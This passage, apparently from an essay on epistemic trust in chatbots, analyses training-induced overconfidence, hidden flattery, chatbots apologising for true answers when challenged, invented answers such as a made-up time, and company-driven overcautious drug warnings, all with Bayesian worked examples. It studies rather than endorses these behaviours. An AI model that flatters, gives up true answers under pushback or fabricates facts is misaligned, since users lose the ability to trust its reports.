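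DeVilling's strongest claim, that truth plays no part in the reward, is also hard to accept. A rater who knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin will mark down an answer that calls the combination safe. Truth affects the reward wherever raters can recognise it, so style should outweigh truth mainly on subjects they can't check. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied six models and found that the training that turned them into chatbots made them slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. This fits a weaker version of the argument, in which training improves answers a little but makes them sound much more certain.

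Sun's results suggest that training on raters' choices could make a chatbot's flattery harder to detect. If raters penalise flattery they notice but reward agreement they don't recognise as flattery, training would remove the compliments and leave the agreement, so the chatbot could sound neutral and independent. None of these studies has tested this.

### Claims of honesty and apologies

A chatbot can also talk about its own sincerity, for example by prefacing an answer with "I'll be honest with you" or apologising after a mistake. None of the experiments above tested either, but the same reasoning applies.

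A claim to be honest is weak evidence of honesty, because a source that meant to deceive would have at least as much reason to make it. People may still respond to such a claim, as one of Todkar's respondents did to a disclaimer.

Apologies look more informative, since we normally apologise for things we have got wrong. In DeVilling's example, when the user pointed out that the model had no access to the time, it rightly apologised and admitted that it should not have given a time. But chatbots often give way when a user objects, and the more often they apologise for true answers, the less informative an apology is. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are true, and a user responds to each one with "Are you sure?" If the chatbot apologises for 90% of its false answers and 60% of its true ones, an apology should lower her probability that the answer is true only from 0.80 to 0.73. If it apologised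 for just 5% of its true answers, an apology should lower that probability to 0.18.

A chatbot's apology also gives no reason to expect the next answer to be better. When a friend apologises for careless advice, we expect her to take more care in future, partly because she will remember the embarrassment. A chatbot that apologises for inventing the time in Tokyo may well invent it again in the next conversation. The user should restore her earlier estimate of its reliability only if something affecting its accuracy has changed, such as the chatbot gaining access to a clock.

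Evidence conflicts on whether a human manner softens the effect of mistakes. *Humanizing Machines* reports earlier findings that human-like systems raise expectations, so that a failure makes users angrier and less satisfied. Colombatto and colleagues cite an older experiment in which errors reduced people's trust less when the agent was human-like. Both could be true, because a user can be angry with a chatbot and still think its next answer is probably right.

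### Distrust of the company

Even a user who thinks a chatbot has no intentions can wonder about the intentions of the company that made it. People seem to think poorly of these companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (August 2026) reported on surveys from both sides of the Atlantic in which the public was wary of AI and trusted the people behind it even less.

These attitudes are compatible, because someone may distrust technology executives over what they might do to jobs or privacy and still believe their chatbot's answers about geography. The relevant considerations for alethic trust are whether the company would gain from a false answer to the question at hand and whether it could make the model give one.

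Suppose a user thinks that a chatbot's sincere answers are true 95% of the time and that its insincere ones, which serve the company, are true 10% of the time. She can't see what anyone would gain by lying about the capital of Mongolia, so she puts the chance that the answer is sincere at 0.99 and the chance that it is true at 0.94. When she asks whether the company has broken privacy law, she puts the chance of sincerity at 0.6, which makes the chance of truth 0.61. Then a newspaper reveals that the company has misled its customers before, and she lowers the chance that the privacy answer is sincere to 0.4. The chance that it is true falls to 0.44, but her confidence in the answer about Mongolia should hardly change.

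Distrust can also make some statements more believable. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the company broke the law. She expects the chatbot to admit this 30% of the time if it is true, and 1% of the time, by mistake, if it is false. A denial then lowers her probability of wrongdoing only from 50% to 41%, but an admission raises it to 97%. Courts and historians reason similarly about statements that people make against their own interests.

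It would be different if she distrusted the company's diligence rather than its honesty. A company that rushes out its models without proper testing may produce one that is wrong more often about everything, including Mongolia. Learning that the company does this should lower her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy on every topic where she has no independent record of it.

The man on warfarin has little reason to fear that the maker of a general chatbot would profit from telling him that ibuprofen is safe. A company worried about lawsuits has an incentive instead to make its chatbot warn against any drug combination that might conceivably do harm. If he suspects this, he should treat a warning as weaker evidence than it sounds and a reassurance as stronger.
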